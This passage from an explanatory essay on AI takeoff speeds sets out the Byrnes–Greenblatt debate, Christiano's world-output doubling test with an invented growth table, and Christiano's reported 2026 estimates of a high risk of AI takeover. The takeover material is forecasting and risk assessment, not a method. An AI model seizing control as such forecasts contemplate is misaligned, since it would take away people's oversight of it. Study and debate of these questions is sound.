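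Byrnes thought it better to compare whole families of programs. In his analogy, language models are like the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and the new kind of AI will be like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this analogy, language models would do a substantial part of human work before the new AI appeared. The new AI would then take a year or two and vast resources to beat the best people, which is very different from a breakthrough in someone's basement.

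Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether human examples would help a brain-like AI. Byrnes imagines giving a person, Alice, a module that makes her repeat whatever she hears Bob say in a given situation. He expects the module to interfere with her understanding, since a clever Alice would sometimes ask Bob what he was talking about instead of repeating him. Greenblatt answered that language models get better at all kinds of things by training on miscellaneous code, and that people learn from others in a similar way, though with much worse memory. In his view, researchers would only need to find some use for the data.

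Another participant argued that natural selection can only keep changes that are useful on their own, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many separate improvements, perhaps twenty. An AI with a few of them might be as good as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take a long time. Someone objected that inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but a person who copies a finished one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes himself answered that an AI with only some of the improvements wouldn't do anything impressive, so the time spent finding the rest wouldn't count toward the crossing.

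Argument alone can't settle this, and the necessary evidence isn't available yet because the leading systems of late 2026 are still language models. Greenblatt's position has better support so far, since AI took years to cross the human range even in chess and Go. Anyone who dismisses language models as the wrong test of the chart also can't cite their quick crossing in mathematics as a success for it.

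### Fast by Christiano's test

AI Impacts notes that the criteria for when a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Christiano's test avoids this ambiguity by using world output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

He expects slow takeoff because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and a worse version of powerful AI would still have a large effect. He expects AI that makes the economy grow by 50% in a year to come years before AI that doubles it in a year. Powerful AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed.

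Christiano considers the comparison between chimps and humans the best argument for fast takeoff. On this argument, an AI like a chimp would be of little use until a small change made it overwhelmingly powerful. He finds the analogy weak because evolution never selected chimps for scientific ability, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can.

Two invented growth paths show how the test works.

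| Year | Growth on the first path | Growth on the second path |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 25% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Output after four years | 2.1 times the start | 1.3 times the start |

A crossing of a few years is compatible with both slow and fast takeoff, because AI could spend the first four years of either going from village idiot to Einstein. By Christiano's test, takeoff is fast if output hardly changes during the crossing and then explodes, and slow if output speeds up gradually over the following decade.

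In the 2025 discussion, one participant thought takeoff had already begun because programs that fall short of general AI were speeding up programming and mathematics. Another replied that the world clearly had not been transformed yet. So anyone who believed that takeoff was under way or that superintelligence was only a few years off was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

Yudkowsky had made a related point in a comment on the Olympiad bet. He listed a four-year doubling of the world economy among the things that seemed more likely if Christiano was right than if he was. Christiano offered to bet on the doubling, and suggested that Yudkowsky might win if the economy grew 50% in one year after growing less than 10% the year before. But Yudkowsky could collect only shortly before he expected the world to end.

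Advocates also object to measuring takeoff by growth in output. In their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed even about how to describe the two views, and Yudkowsky called some of Christiano's phrasing "disingenuous". The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI could bring about a point of no return well before growth accelerates. New technology may also lower measured output at first. If output never doubles within a year, the test has no result.

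Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance even when he was the leading gradualist. By November 2026 he was telling an audience in Toronto that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as quoted by Wells (2026) in *Driverless*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants AI companies to stop their work on algorithms right away.

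In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the companies don't slow down. After three years of 3% growth, output would have to rise by 83% in the fourth to complete a four-year doubling. If superintelligence did arrive within a year and then doubled output within another, takeoff would almost certainly be fast by Christiano's own test, although AI would by then have spent more than three years in the human range.
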